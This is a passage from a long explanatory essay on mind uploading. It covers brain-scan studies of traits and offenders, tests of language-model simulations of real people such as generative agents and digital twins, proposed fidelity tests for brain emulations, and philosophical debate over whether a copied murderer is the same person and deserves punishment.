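| Largest such link that held up in a second group (Marek and colleagues) | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |
| Many connections and fluid intelligence (Mantwill and colleagues) | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
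| Many connections and grip strength (Mantwill and colleagues) | 0.44 | 19% | 65% |
| Wiring asymmetry and a fly's path (Linneweber and colleagues) | 0.67 | 45% | 73% |

The scans predicted grip strength better than reasoning ability. They may have picked up differences in sex and body size, which affect both the brain and the muscles. If so, the brain features may not be what makes people stronger.

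The fly result is much stronger than any of the human ones. The fly researchers had genetically identical animals, a simple habit, and a microscope that showed the relevant fibers. Human studies have none of these advantages, so we would expect weak results from them even if human traits depended just as closely on wiring.

### Scans of offenders

In *Brain Abnormalities in Murderers Indicated by Positron Emission Tomography* (1997), Adrian Raine and colleagues scanned the brains of 41 murderers who were pleading not guilty by reason of insanity and 41 other people matched to them by age and sex. The scans showed that, on average, the murderers' brains used less glucose in several regions, including the prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and restrain themselves.

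People who plead insanity are unusual among murderers. Many have a mental illness or an old head injury, either of which could explain the result, and Raine and colleagues cautioned against applying it to violent offenders in general. A difference in averages also allows a great deal of overlap, so some of the murderers could have had more active prefrontal regions than some of the people who had never hurt anyone.

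In *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues scanned the brains of 96 male prisoners who were about to be released, to try to predict which of them would be arrested again. During the scan, the men had to press a button for one letter and hold back for another. The researchers then followed them for up to four years. After the researchers allowed for other risk factors, men with less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling impulses, had about twice the odds of being arrested again.

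The practical effect of doubling the odds depends on the starting rate. If 40% of the men with high activity were rearrested, their odds would be 40 to 60. Doubling them gives 80 to 60, or a 57% chance of rearrest for men with low activity. A parole board that kept all the men with low activity in prison would be wrong about 43% of them. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of conduct, because it depends partly on the police.

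Studies of psychopathy bear more directly on character. Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, lack of remorse and impulsive or antisocial behavior, which psychologists usually rate from interviews and records. Brain scans have not shown a consistent sign of it. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared MRI studies of brain structure in psychopathy with the reviews that summarize them. Negative findings made up a smaller share of the results in the reviews than in the original studies, so the reviews made the evidence look more consistent than it was.

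### Why screening for rare traits goes wrong

Even a far better test than any of these would mislead people who used it to look for something rare. Suppose a brain scan could detect a serious tendency to violence with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, meaning that it correctly flags 80% of the people who have the tendency and correctly clears 80% of those who don't. Suppose also that 1% of people have it. A laboratory that scanned 10,000 people would get these results:

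| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent tendency | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No violent tendency | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 people flagged, or about 4%, would have the tendency. Mistaken flags outnumber correct ones because there are so many more peaceful people.

The same test would look excellent in a study like Raine's, with equal numbers of offenders and other people, because 80% of those flagged would be offenders. So a laboratory screening candidates for uploading couldn't take its error rate from such a study. It could still use the scan as one piece of evidence, since a flagged person would be about four times as likely as the average person to have the tendency. But it would need other ways to find out which of the 2,060 flagged people were dangerous.

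### Copying a trait without being able to find it

None of these failures shows that a sufficiently detailed copy would lack its original's character. An office worker can copy every clause of a contract in a language he doesn't read, as long as the photocopier is sharp enough to reproduce the letters. He would need to know the language only to find a particular clause, such as the one about late payment. A brain scan that blends 400,000 neurons into one signal is like a photocopy too blurred to read, so failing to find a trait in it reveals little about whether the original brain had that trait.

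To read the offender's temper from his brain, researchers would also need to know what violent tempers have in common across brains that differ in many other ways. There may be no single pattern. One man might lash out because he sees threats everywhere and another because he can't stop himself once he is angry, and a study that grouped them together might find nothing. A copy of either man wouldn't need a shared pattern, because it would only have to reproduce his own brain.

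The comparison with a photocopier is imperfect, because a photocopier treats every mark on the page alike, while the builders of an emulation have to decide what to measure and fill in what they can't. Whenever they use a typical value, they are assuming that the difference doesn't matter. The less they understand about how brains produce character, the less reason they have to trust that assumption. Copying without understanding is therefore riskier for features they infer than for those they measure directly.

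The weak correlations more likely mean that MRI misses the finer differences between healthy brains than that those differences have no effect. Damage to the brain can plainly change what people do, and Marek and colleagues note that studies of brain lesions find larger effects than studies of ordinary differences. Correlations could also be weak because people's conduct depends so much on their circumstances that they have few stable traits to copy, which would be worse for the prospect of copying character. But this explanation fits intelligence badly. The thinking test used with the children had a reliability of 0.90, so it was measuring something stable, and the scans still predicted it poorly.

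A working copy might eventually make traits easier to find. Researchers can't record every neuron in a living person, or insult him a thousand times under exactly the same conditions. They could do both with a copy of the offender, and change one group of connections at a time to see which changes made it less likely to lash out. Until they had done so, they could copy his temper but not remove it. They might also be able to tell the astronaut's copy from the offender's by matching each to an earlier scan of its original, but still be unable to tell from the data alone which one was violent.

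## Simulated versions of 1,052 people: how to test whether a copy keeps individual differences

Brain scans can't yet show whether a copy has kept the original person's character, so testers would have to compare how the two behave. No one has a digital copy of a human brain to test, but researchers have used language models to simulate thousands of real people and compared the simulations' answers with those people's own.

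These stand-ins imitate what someone has said, like the model trained on a diary, and don't copy the person's brain. Their scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether emulation would work. But they do show how easily a stand-in can score well on a test after losing most of what distinguishes one person from another.

### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built stand-ins, which they call agents, for 1,052 American adults. They did it as follows:

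1. An AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours. It followed a script by sociologists, which began with the person's life story, and it added its own follow-up questions.
2. Each person then answered survey questions, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments.
3. Two weeks later, each person did everything except the interview again.
4. To question an agent, the researchers gave a language model the full transcript and told it to imitate that person.

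The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and beliefs. The agents chose the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. People don't always agree with themselves either, and after two weeks they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

normalized accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's own consistency = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

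A score of 1 would mean that an agent predicted someone's answers as well as the person repeated them when asked again. The adjustment is reasonable because we shouldn't expect a copy of the astronaut to match answers she wouldn't give twice.

Random guessing would have scored about 0.33, and agents that knew only a person's age, race, gender and political views scored 0.71. Most of the 0.85 was therefore available without more personal detail, so it doesn't mean that the agents captured 85% of what makes each person distinctive. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of individuals, adds that the result covers only questionnaires and set tasks. The researchers didn't test whether friends or relatives could tell an agent from the person, and they didn't follow the two over time.

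### How identical stand-ins can score well

Suppose 100 people say whether they would hit a man who insulted them. Ten of them, including the offender, say yes. A uniform model gives the majority answer, no, for everyone. A personal model answers yes for 8 of the 10 people who said yes, but also for 12 of the 90 who said no. Suppose also that people give the same answer 95% of the time when asked again.

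| | Uniform model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Normalized accuracy | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| People who would hit him, correctly identified | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correlation with people's answers | None | 0.50 |
| Chance of telling someone who said yes from someone who said no | 50% | 83% |

The uniform model is more accurate, but it is wrong about everyone who would hit the man. Accuracy is an average over all 100 people, so losing a trait that few of them have barely lowers it. Great steadiness in an emergency and a readiness to hurt people are both uncommon, so accuracy is a poor test of whether copies of the astronaut and the offender have kept them.

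*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports*, a 2026 revision of the agent study, reports a very similar result. The researchers trained a language model on some participants' choices in the money games and had it predict other participants' choices from a few demographic facts. The model predicted the same choices for everyone, yet its average error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than the 0.28 for agents given each person's interview.

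### Digital twins in 19 new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. Other researchers can use these data to build and test stand-ins for the respondents, called digital twins in this field.

The largest such test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), is by an overlapping team. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The team measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to its person's. For example, a twin that answered 6 when its person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The team also calculated the correlation across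 people, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model given the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

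The generic model, which had no information about individuals, still had a small positive correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question. Adding 500 personal answers raised accuracy by only 0.014. It more than doubled the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 ranks two people correctly only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average their answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented.

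A better language model might not help much. Peng and colleagues tried several, and the best correlation they got was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical program separately for each outcome, using up to 650 participants' real answers for that outcome, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the problem is that the questionnaires don't contain enough information to predict what someone will do in a new situation. An emulation would start from different data, so these figures don't show how well it would do.

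The 2026 revision of the agent study is more encouraging. Park and colleagues used a newer language model and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Agents given both a person's interview and the person's other survey answers agreed with that person on 73% of questions and with a generic model on 64%. For agents given only demographic facts, the figures were 61% and 75%, so the extra information made the agents more individual. Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before then.

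The revision also allows a stricter reading of the original score. Agents built from interviews alone matched people's answers 69.4% of the time, and people repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so normalized accuracy was about 0.87. But agents given only demographic facts matched 60.4% of answers, which is 19.1 percentage points below people's own consistency. The interviews closed 9 points of that gap, or 47%.

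The agents probably did better than the twins partly because their test was easier. The General Social Survey measures settled attitudes, many on subjects that come up in the interview, whereas Peng and colleagues used many new tasks.

### Measuring whether differences survive

Stand-ins can match a group's average without matching any individual in it. In the 2024 study, effect sizes in the five experiments correlated at 0.98 between agents and people, but the correlation was still 0.93 for agents that knew only demographic facts. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore uses the Twin-2K-500 data to measure whether twins reproduce the average difference between two experimental conditions. It separately measures how well each twin's answers track those of its own person, which is the only one of the two measures relevant to whether a copy keeps someone's character.

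Even a correlation can mislead if researchers calculate it in the wrong direction. The money games included one in which people decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger, and another in which they chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Researchers can take one person and compare her five choices with her agent's five choices. An agent does well on this if it knows which games make people in general more generous. Or they can take one game and compare everyone's choices with those of their agents, which shows whether the generous people have generous agents. The 2026 revision reports both:

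| | Correlation within each person, across games | Correlation across people, within each game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with demographic facts only | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Agents built from interviews | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The demographic agents look better in the left-hand column, but they barely reflected the differences between individuals. Interviews helped only a little. The agents captured people's stated attitudes much better than how those people behaved with real money, so what a copy says about itself may be a poor guide to its character.

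A correlation across people also doesn't show whether differences have kept their size. Suppose the astronaut rates her temper at 2 out of 7 and the offender rates his at 6, while their copies give 3.9 and 4.1. The copies are in the right order, but the difference has almost vanished. Testers can detect this by dividing the standard deviation of the copies' scores by that of the originals'. A ratio of 1 means the copies vary as much as the people do. For agents built from interviews, the ratio was 0.84 on survey questions with ordered answers and 0.43 in the games.

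Some shrinkage is sensible in a forecast, because a forecaster who is unsure about someone makes smaller errors by guessing near the average. In a copy, shrinkage would suggest that the builders' typical values had replaced the person's own. But a ratio of 1 wouldn't show that each copy matched its original, because swapping the copies of the astronaut and the offender would leave the ratio unchanged.

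A blind matching test like the one proposed for ten flies, in which a tester tries to pair each copy with its original, would expose a swap. The tester should match people by ability and character, because brain scans can identify someone from connections that are useless for predicting her abilities. The originals should also be alike in age, sex, education and occupation. If the astronaut is the only pilot in the group, the tester can recognize her copy by its knowledge of flying, even if it has lost her composure. Picking her copy out from those of ten other astronauts would be a much better test.

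### Keeping a person's inconsistency

Someone's changes from day to day are part of what a copy has to reproduce. Suppose the offender would hit back on 80% of evenings and walk away on the other 20%, at random. If testers observe him on two evenings, he will do the same thing on both with a probability of:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A perfect copy would also match him 68% of the time. A crude model that always hit back would match him 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18. It would score higher than the perfect copy because it never reproduces the evenings when he controls himself.

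The interview-based agents were more consistent than the people they represented. When tested twice, the agents gave the same survey answer 96% of the time, while the people did so 80% of the time. In the games, the agents repeated 89% of their choices and the people 53%. Testers therefore need to compare how much a copy and its original each vary between repeated tests, as well as how often they agree with each other.

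### A test for a brain emulation

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing a copy at two levels. Network tests would compare features of brain activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they fire together. Behavioral tests would cover memory, planning, attention, language, movement and social understanding, along with the person's own memories and professional skills.

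Linssen and Koene want these tests to guide the builders as well as to check the result. Extra detail costs money, and the tests could show where it is worth the cost. For example, a simulation advances in small steps of time, and halving the step typically doubles the computing needed. If the step is too long, neurons can fire together when they shouldn't. Builders could run a copy with both step lengths and see whether the shorter one brought it closer to the original. They also point out that details with small effects can have a large effect in combination, so testing them one at a time might miss it.

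In their scheme, a higher test score isn't necessarily better, because the copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Builders who adjust a copy until it passes a set of tests can't use those same tests to prove that it is faithful, so they would have to hold some tests back.

Most of the tests that Linssen and Koene describe measure abilities. For the astronaut and the offender, testers would need to give as much weight to temperament and moral choice:

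| What to compare | The astronaut and her copy | The offender and his copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Docking a simulated spacecraft by hand after an instrument fails | Solving a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead |
| Temperament | How soon attention returns to the task after an alarm | What happens after another player's insult |
| Moral choice | Whether she reports a mistake that nobody else has noticed | Whether he returns money that someone paid him by accident |

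Testing would begin before the scan. The astronaut would do the tasks on many days, sometimes rested and sometimes short of sleep, and a group of similar astronauts would do them too. Everyone would work in the virtual setting that the copy would later use, so that a difference in surroundings wouldn't look like a difference in character. Linssen and Koene recommend testing a copy directly after the upload, because leaving a biological body behind could change someone's personality and goals. In a later test, those changes would be hard to tell apart from copying errors.

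For each task, testers could then calculate:

difference = |copy's average − original's average| / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the original's day-to-day results. Suppose the astronaut takes an average of 60 seconds to deal with a simulated leak, with s = 5 seconds, and her copy averages 64. The difference is 4 / 5 = 0.8 standard deviations, so the copy's typical performance is well within her range. But if the other astronauts average 66 seconds, the copy is closer to them than to her. Over enough sessions, testers could distinguish a real shift toward the average from a few slow days. So a copy should fall within its original's normal variation and also be closer to the original than to similar people.

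With only one copy, testers can't calculate a correlation or a ratio of spreads across people, because both require many pairs of copies and originals. They would have to rely on the comparison group. They could restart the copy from the same saved state before every session, so it would never remember the previous one. But the astronaut would remember hers and might improve with practice, so testers would need several equally difficult versions of each task.

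### What the test would miss

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that some of the most important behavior is rare. If a copy stays calm in n separate emergencies, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 emergencies without a failure, it might still panic in 1 out of every 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 emergencies without a failure. If each lasted an hour, the tests would cost at least $600 million at the lower running cost estimated earlier.

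Even then, the testers would have nothing to compare the results with. The astronaut may have faced three or four real emergencies in her life, and nobody could put her through 30,000. The tests could show that the copy rarely panics, but not that it panics as rarely as she would have. It would also be unethical to make her believe she was about to die, and just as unethical to do this to a copy that could feel fear.

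She and her copy might also both behave better when they know they are being tested. Peng and colleagues found that twins matched people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, apparently because the twins favored that answer. A copy might not share this bias, but a test of honesty is still weak if the person taking it can guess its purpose.

Because scanning destroys the brain, testers also have to choose every task before the scan. If they later suspect that the copy is less patient with slow colleagues than the astronaut was, they may have only records and other people's memories of her to check against. And if the copy is more reckless a year after the scan, the earlier tests can't show whether the same year would have made her more reckless too.

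## The copied offender: is it the same person, and is it guilty?

Even if a copy of the offender passed every test of fidelity, a court would still have to decide whether it was the man who had committed his crimes. Suppose he kills a neighbor during an argument in March. In June, before his trial, a laboratory scans his brain, destroying it, and starts a copy. The copy remembers the argument and the killing, has his temper, and expects to go to prison.

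### Exactly alike, but perhaps not the same man

Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Two new coins can be exactly alike, but if you spend one you still have the other. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would think and feel just as he does. But Chalmers would still be alive if someone killed the twin, and the police would have no reason to arrest him for a killing the twin committed.

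A person's character can also change without making him a different person. A man may come out of prison after thirty years much gentler than he went in, but he is still the same man. So even if the copy kept the offender's character perfectly, that would show only that the two were alike, not that they were the same person.

Guilt also requires someone to blame. If only living tissue can have experiences, the copy feels nothing, and locking it up punishes nobody. Chalmers argues that experience doesn't require living tissue by imagining surgeons who replace a person's brain, one part at a time, with circuits that do exactly the same job. The person's behavior never changes. If circuits couldn't support experience, his would have to either vanish when the surgeons replaced one tiny part or fade away while he sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both hard to believe,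 so he thinks the experience would probably last. His argument depends on circuits being able to do exactly what living cells do, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

### Reasons to think the copy is the killer

Many philosophers think that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. As the philosopher Eric Olson describes this view, the copy's mental life would resemble the offender's and be caused by it, much as your mental life today resembles and is caused by yesterday's.

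In the seventeenth century, John Locke connected justice with continuity of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes his question about punishing someone for acts he doesn't remember: "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?" The copy remembers the killing, so by Locke's standard it is guilty.

Requiring direct memory of the act is too strict, though. The offender might have forgotten the killing by the age of 80, but few people would conclude that someone else had done it. Modern versions of the view therefore allow overlapping chains of memory. The man of 80 remembers being 60, the man of 60 remembered being 40, and the man of 40 remembered the killing.

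Chalmers adds an argument from gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of the offender's brain with circuits each month, so that nothing biological is left after 100 months. It is hard to believe any one of these operations would turn him into somebody else. If none of them did, the man with the artificial brain is still the man who killed the neighbor. The surgeons could speed up the process until it took only seconds, and it isn't obvious why replacing everything at once would be different.

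Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, extend this reasoning to the kind of scan that destroyed the offender's brain. They argue that replacing a whole brain instantly is equivalent to scanning it and building the same artificial brain somewhere else. If so, it is inconsistent to claim that the offender would survive slow replacement but not the scan.

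Someone who doubts that he survives has two good replies. One is that survival might come in degrees, so that a little of him dies each month. The other is that the partly replaced brains might be what preserves his identity from one stage to the next. Sailors can replace every plank of a ship over the years and still have the same ship, but if they build an exact duplicate from scratch, they arguably have a new one. Even if Wiley and Koene are right that the two methods are equivalent, both might kill him.

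### Reasons to think he is dead

On a biological view, a person survives only as long as his brain or body does. On this view, the offender died in June when the laboratory destroyed his brain, and the copy is a new person who remembers the murder but didn't commit it.

The best argument that the copy is a different person begins with a scanner that leaves the offender alive. Chalmers imagines being scanned this way himself, so that BioDave gets up from the scanner and DigiDave wakes in the computer. It is natural to think that BioDave is the original Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. Likewise, if the offender and his copy were in adjoining rooms, the police would arrest the biological man. If he then died of a heart attack in his cell, nothing about the copy would change, so it is hard to see how his death could turn the copy into him. And if it can't, destroying his brain during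 the scan can't do so either.

One reply to this argument is that a person continues as whatever is most closely related to him afterward. While the man is alive, he is his own closest continuer, and once he dies, the copy is. The drawback is that whether the copy committed a murder would then depend on whether the original man is still alive.

The biological view has difficulties too. Some people live on after surgeons remove half of their brain, so a person can survive without a whole brain. If the offender's brain were replaced gradually, someone who holds this view would have to say when he died, or accept that he died by degrees without anyone, including him, noticing.

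In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) suggests that future discoveries might change the debate. Before anyone knew about genes, people could reasonably have thought that a man was a child's father if he acted as the father and everyone treated him as the father. Genetics then revealed a further fact that matters to many people and in many laws. Kent thinks a science of consciousness might similarly reveal a further fact about identity, for example one that gives people a reason to accept only one successor for each person. But he doesn't claim that such a fact exists.

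### When one man becomes two

If the laboratory starts two copies from the same scan, they are two individuals, because they wake in different rooms and one can be asleep while the other is awake. The offender can't be numerically identical to both, because then they would be identical to each other, and neither has a better claim to be him. People who think psychological continuity makes someone the same person therefore usually say that the offender is neither copy, although he would have survived if the laboratory had started only one.

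Derek Parfit thought cases like this show that identity isn't what matters. In his Branch-Line Case, a machine makes a Replica of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth with a few days to live. When he pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing, so he accepts that the Replica is someone else. But he argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that his psychology continues. The Replica will look after his children and write the book he has planned (Parfit 1987).

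If Parfit is right, executing an offender while his copy goes free is hardly a punishment, because the offender loses very little. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who want to upload in order to survive need a view like Parfit's to show that uploading could preserve them, but that on such a view personal survival does not matter in the way they assume.

Defenders of branching identity think consciousness can split and continue in more than one individual. They point out that either half of a brain can sustain a person when the other half is gone. They argue that if the left half alone would carry on someone's consciousness, it should still do so when the right half also survives. On one version of this view, a copy continues the original if it has at least half of his psychological structure. Both copies would then remember the murder as something that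 really happened in their own past.

They avoid the contradiction by dropping the requirement that a person continue as only one individual. Critics reply that Parfit's view explains everything this one does. The disagreement matters less for a court than it might seem, because on both views each copy has the same relation to the killer.

The philosopher David Lewis kept strict identity by holding that two people shared one body all along and separated when it divided, as Pummer (2014) explains in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*. On this account, two people would have killed the neighbor. Both copies would be guilty in the ordinary sense, but the number of people who killed him in March would depend on whether a laboratory copied the killer in June.

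In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), Mark Walker rejects Lewis's account and instead distinguishes a type from its tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed book is a token of it. His *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) had argued that uploading preserves the type of person someone is. Jonah Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would require a mind to be something abstract that can have many instances, as a book has many copies, but he uses this to criticize Chalmers, who doesn't think of minds that way. The distinction also makes guilt puzzling, because an abstract type can't stab anyone. The stabbing was done by one particular man, and a court would need a reason to blame the other tokens of his type.

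The table shows whom each view picks out as the man who killed the neighbor.

| View | One copy, original destroyed | Two copies, original destroyed | One copy, original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, with only one continuer allowed | The copy | Neither copy | Neither, if taken literally |
| Closest continuer | The copy | No clear answer, because the copies tie | The original |
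| Biological | Nobody, because he is dead | Nobody, because he is dead | The original |
| Parfit | The copy, though identity isn't what matters | Neither, but what matters continues in both | What matters continues in both |
| Branching | The copy | Both copies | Both the original and the copy |

The top right-hand entry is a serious problem for the strict psychological view. If a harmless scan were enough to end a man's existence, a murderer could have his brain copied, and the man left in his body would not be the murderer. Defenders of the view would probably add that a person's own brain takes priority, which brings them closer to the biological view.

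### How people judge

Philosophers are divided about a closely related case, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports a 2009 poll of 931 philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned toward survival and 31% toward death. Those who held a psychological view of identity favored survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological view favored death by 70% to 12%. In a later poll, 35.2% said survival and 40.1% said death.

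*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival whether an ideal emulation would revive the person and continue their experience. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, three leaned that way, five leaned toward or expected the opposite, and one was unsure. The respondents came from the researchers' own networks and a conference, and many have devoted years to the field, so the 73% in favor is weak evidence of what other people think.

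One respondent noted that a faithful emulation of someone who believed they would survive uploading would still believe it. A murderer's copy will therefore say "I did it" if the murderer thought uploading was survival, and may say that the murderer is dead if he thought it was death. Because the copy inherits this belief from the original, its statement is not evidence of whether uploading is survival.

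In work published in 2014 and 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that when ordinary people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give moral traits more weight than other mental traits, including memory. Part of this research involved the families of people with dementia. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people are more inclined to see someone as a different person if he has become morally worse than if he has become morally better.

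These findings suggest that people would readily see the offender in a copy that had his cruelty but had lost some of his memories. They are weaker evidence about numerical identity, because a woman who says that her husband isn't the man she married may mean only that he has changed a great deal, not that the man she married no longer exists.

### Whether each copy deserves the full sentence

Pummer investigates guilt with a case much like the offender's. A man murders a woman who cut in front of him in line, then sincerely repents. A week later, a car crash separates the halves of his brain, and surgeons transplant each half into a new body. Pummer calls the two survivors Lefty and Righty. Suppose that the man deserved 20 years in prison:

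1. If only Lefty had survived, Lefty would have deserved 20 years.
2. How much Lefty deserves can't depend on whether somebody else exists, so he also deserves 20 years if Righty survives.
3. The same reasoning applies to Righty, so together they deserve 40 years.
4. But dividing a person surely can't increase the total amount of punishment that anyone deserves.

With ten copies of the offender, the total punishment would be 200 years for one killing. Pummer concludes that we must either accept this or give up the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering benefits nobody.

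A court could keep the total punishment from growing with the number of copies by dividing the sentence among them, but then a killer's ten copies would each serve only 2 years of a 20-year sentence. Or it could hold that only someone numerically identical to the murderer deserves punishment. On the psychological view that allows only one continuer, a single copy would then be guilty but two copies would both be innocent, so an offender could escape punishment by paying for a second copy.

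*There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, a reply to Pummer, agrees that both survivors deserve the full sentence but stresses that they deserve it for a single act. This matters if copies can later merge. Pummer imagines that Angela, who deserves 20 years, divides into a million people, who then merge with Barbara, who deserves 15. If we count people, the result looks like a million serious offenders combined with one lesser one, so the merged person should get a harsher sentence than if Angela and Barbara had merged directly. That seems absurd. Counting acts instead avoids this, because there are two crimes in either case and so the sentence is the same.

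Counting acts seems right, and it makes the larger total less strange. If two accomplices commit a murder together, each may get 20 years, and few people would say they should split one sentence. But each accomplice decided to take part, while the offender's two copies share a single past decision that neither had a chance to refuse. If they each deserve the full sentence, it is because each has the same relation to that decision as the man himself would have had.

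Jeff Sebo (2015), in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, offers a way to hold the copies responsible without settling whether they are the offender. Sebo argues that people can be complicit in a past act, or open to criticism or liable for it, even if a different agent carried it out. We already hold people responsible in these ways for what others did. The copy might owe the neighbor's family compensation if it had taken over the offender's money, and it should be criticized if it still thought the neighbor deserved what happened. It is less clear whether either would justify 20 years in prison.

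### A copy edited to be harmless

If the laboratory could remove the copy's violent temper before starting it, which nobody knows how to do, the copy would be no more dangerous than most people. Anyone who thinks offenders should be punished because they deserve it would probably still want to punish the copy. Pummer describes this belief as applying even to people who have repented and become virtuous. An edited copy seems to have a weaker claim to mercy than they do, because they changed their own minds by thinking about what they had done, whereas technicians changed the copy's.

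Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that someone may deserve less punishment for a crime if his psychological connection to the person who committed it is weak. Removing the offender's temper would weaken that connection somewhat, and removing his memories, friendships and ambitions as well would leave very little of it. But the argument applies to biological people too, so a murderer who changed just as much over forty years in prison would have an equal claim to a lighter sentence.

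Killers might exploit whichever rule the law uses to decide whether someone is still the same person. A comment on Walker's earlier paper, in *Personal Identity and Uploading by Mark Walker*, gives the example of Hatfield, who hates McCoy so much that he agrees to a complete change of memory and personality in exchange for killing him. The man who remains is peaceful and can't remember the feud. If the law relied on psychological continuity, Hatfield would have got away with murder, at least as he sees it. A biological rule would prevent this but would let him escape by uploading instead.

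Punishing copies might deter crimes even if the copies were innocent. A man who expects to wake up as his copy will care what happens to it, whether or not he is right. But it is unjust to punish an innocent copy to deter someone else, so a court that relied on deterrence would still have to decide whether the copy is the same person as the offender.

### Debts and contracts

Suppose in January the offender borrowed $10,000 and signed a contract to work for a company for five years. On a psychological view, the single copy is the man who signed, so it has to repay the loan and do the work, while on a biological view it agreed to neither. It might still have to repay the loan if it took over his bank account, because an heir usually receives only what is left after creditors are paid.

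Ordinary people disagree about this almost as much as philosophers do. Hamm (2023), in *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?*, describes research led by the psychologist John Protzko, who asked people about a debtor whose brain had been transplanted into a new body. About a third thought the obligations stayed with the old body, about a third that they followed the mind, and the rest divided them between the two. Lawyers, accountants and bankers were more likely than others to favor the body. The study was about brain transplants, so we can only guess how people would answer about uploading. But those who think a debt stays with the old body when the living brain moves probably wouldn't expect it to follow a digital copy.

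With two copies, money is easier to deal with than guilt. The bank is owed $10,000 only once, so a court could make both copies responsible for the debt and cancel it as soon as either had paid. But if each copy deserves 20 years in prison, one can't serve the other's sentence. The employment contract is harder than the loan, because if both copies had to honor it in full, the company would get ten years of work from a five-year contract.

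Parfit's argument about degrees also applies to promises. If the copy soon became very different from the man who signed, the contract would bind it less. The company could avoid much of the uncertainty by asking the copy to sign again after it woke up, and accepting that it might refuse.

### Innocent but dangerous

Blame for a past act usually goes together with precaution against future ones, because a man who has killed is more likely than most people to kill again. If an offender is copied, one can be justified without the other.

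Suppose the laboratory had scanned the offender in February, with a method that left him alive, and he killed the neighbor in March. The February copy has his temper but has never killed anyone and remembers no killing. It is innocent on every view in the table, because it separated from him before the crime. Yet it may be as dangerous as he was, and the murder is new evidence of how dangerous he was. An edited copy made in June could be guilty on several of those views but no threat to anybody.

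A society could protect itself from the February copy much as it protects itself from someone with a serious infection. Doctors may isolate a patient who has done nothing wrong while he can infect others, but they should be no stricter than safety requires and have no reason to make him suffer. The copy's keepers could likewise let it live and work where it couldn't hurt people, and lift the restrictions if good evidence showed that it was safe. Locking it in a cell for twenty years because the neighbor's family wanted justice would be a punishment, which the copy has done nothing to deserve.

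A court deciding on precautions against the copy needs to know whether it kept the offender's dispositions, not whether it is the same man. That depends on how accurate the copy was and what has happened to it since it started. A poor copy might be less or more prone to anger than he was, so his record would be a less reliable guide to its conduct.

The astronaut's case works the same way. Her copy deserves the medal she won for an earlier flight only if it is the woman who flew, or can at least inherit her achievements. Whether it can be trusted to fly depends on whether it still has her skill and composure.

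## Choosing the first person to upload as astronauts are chosen

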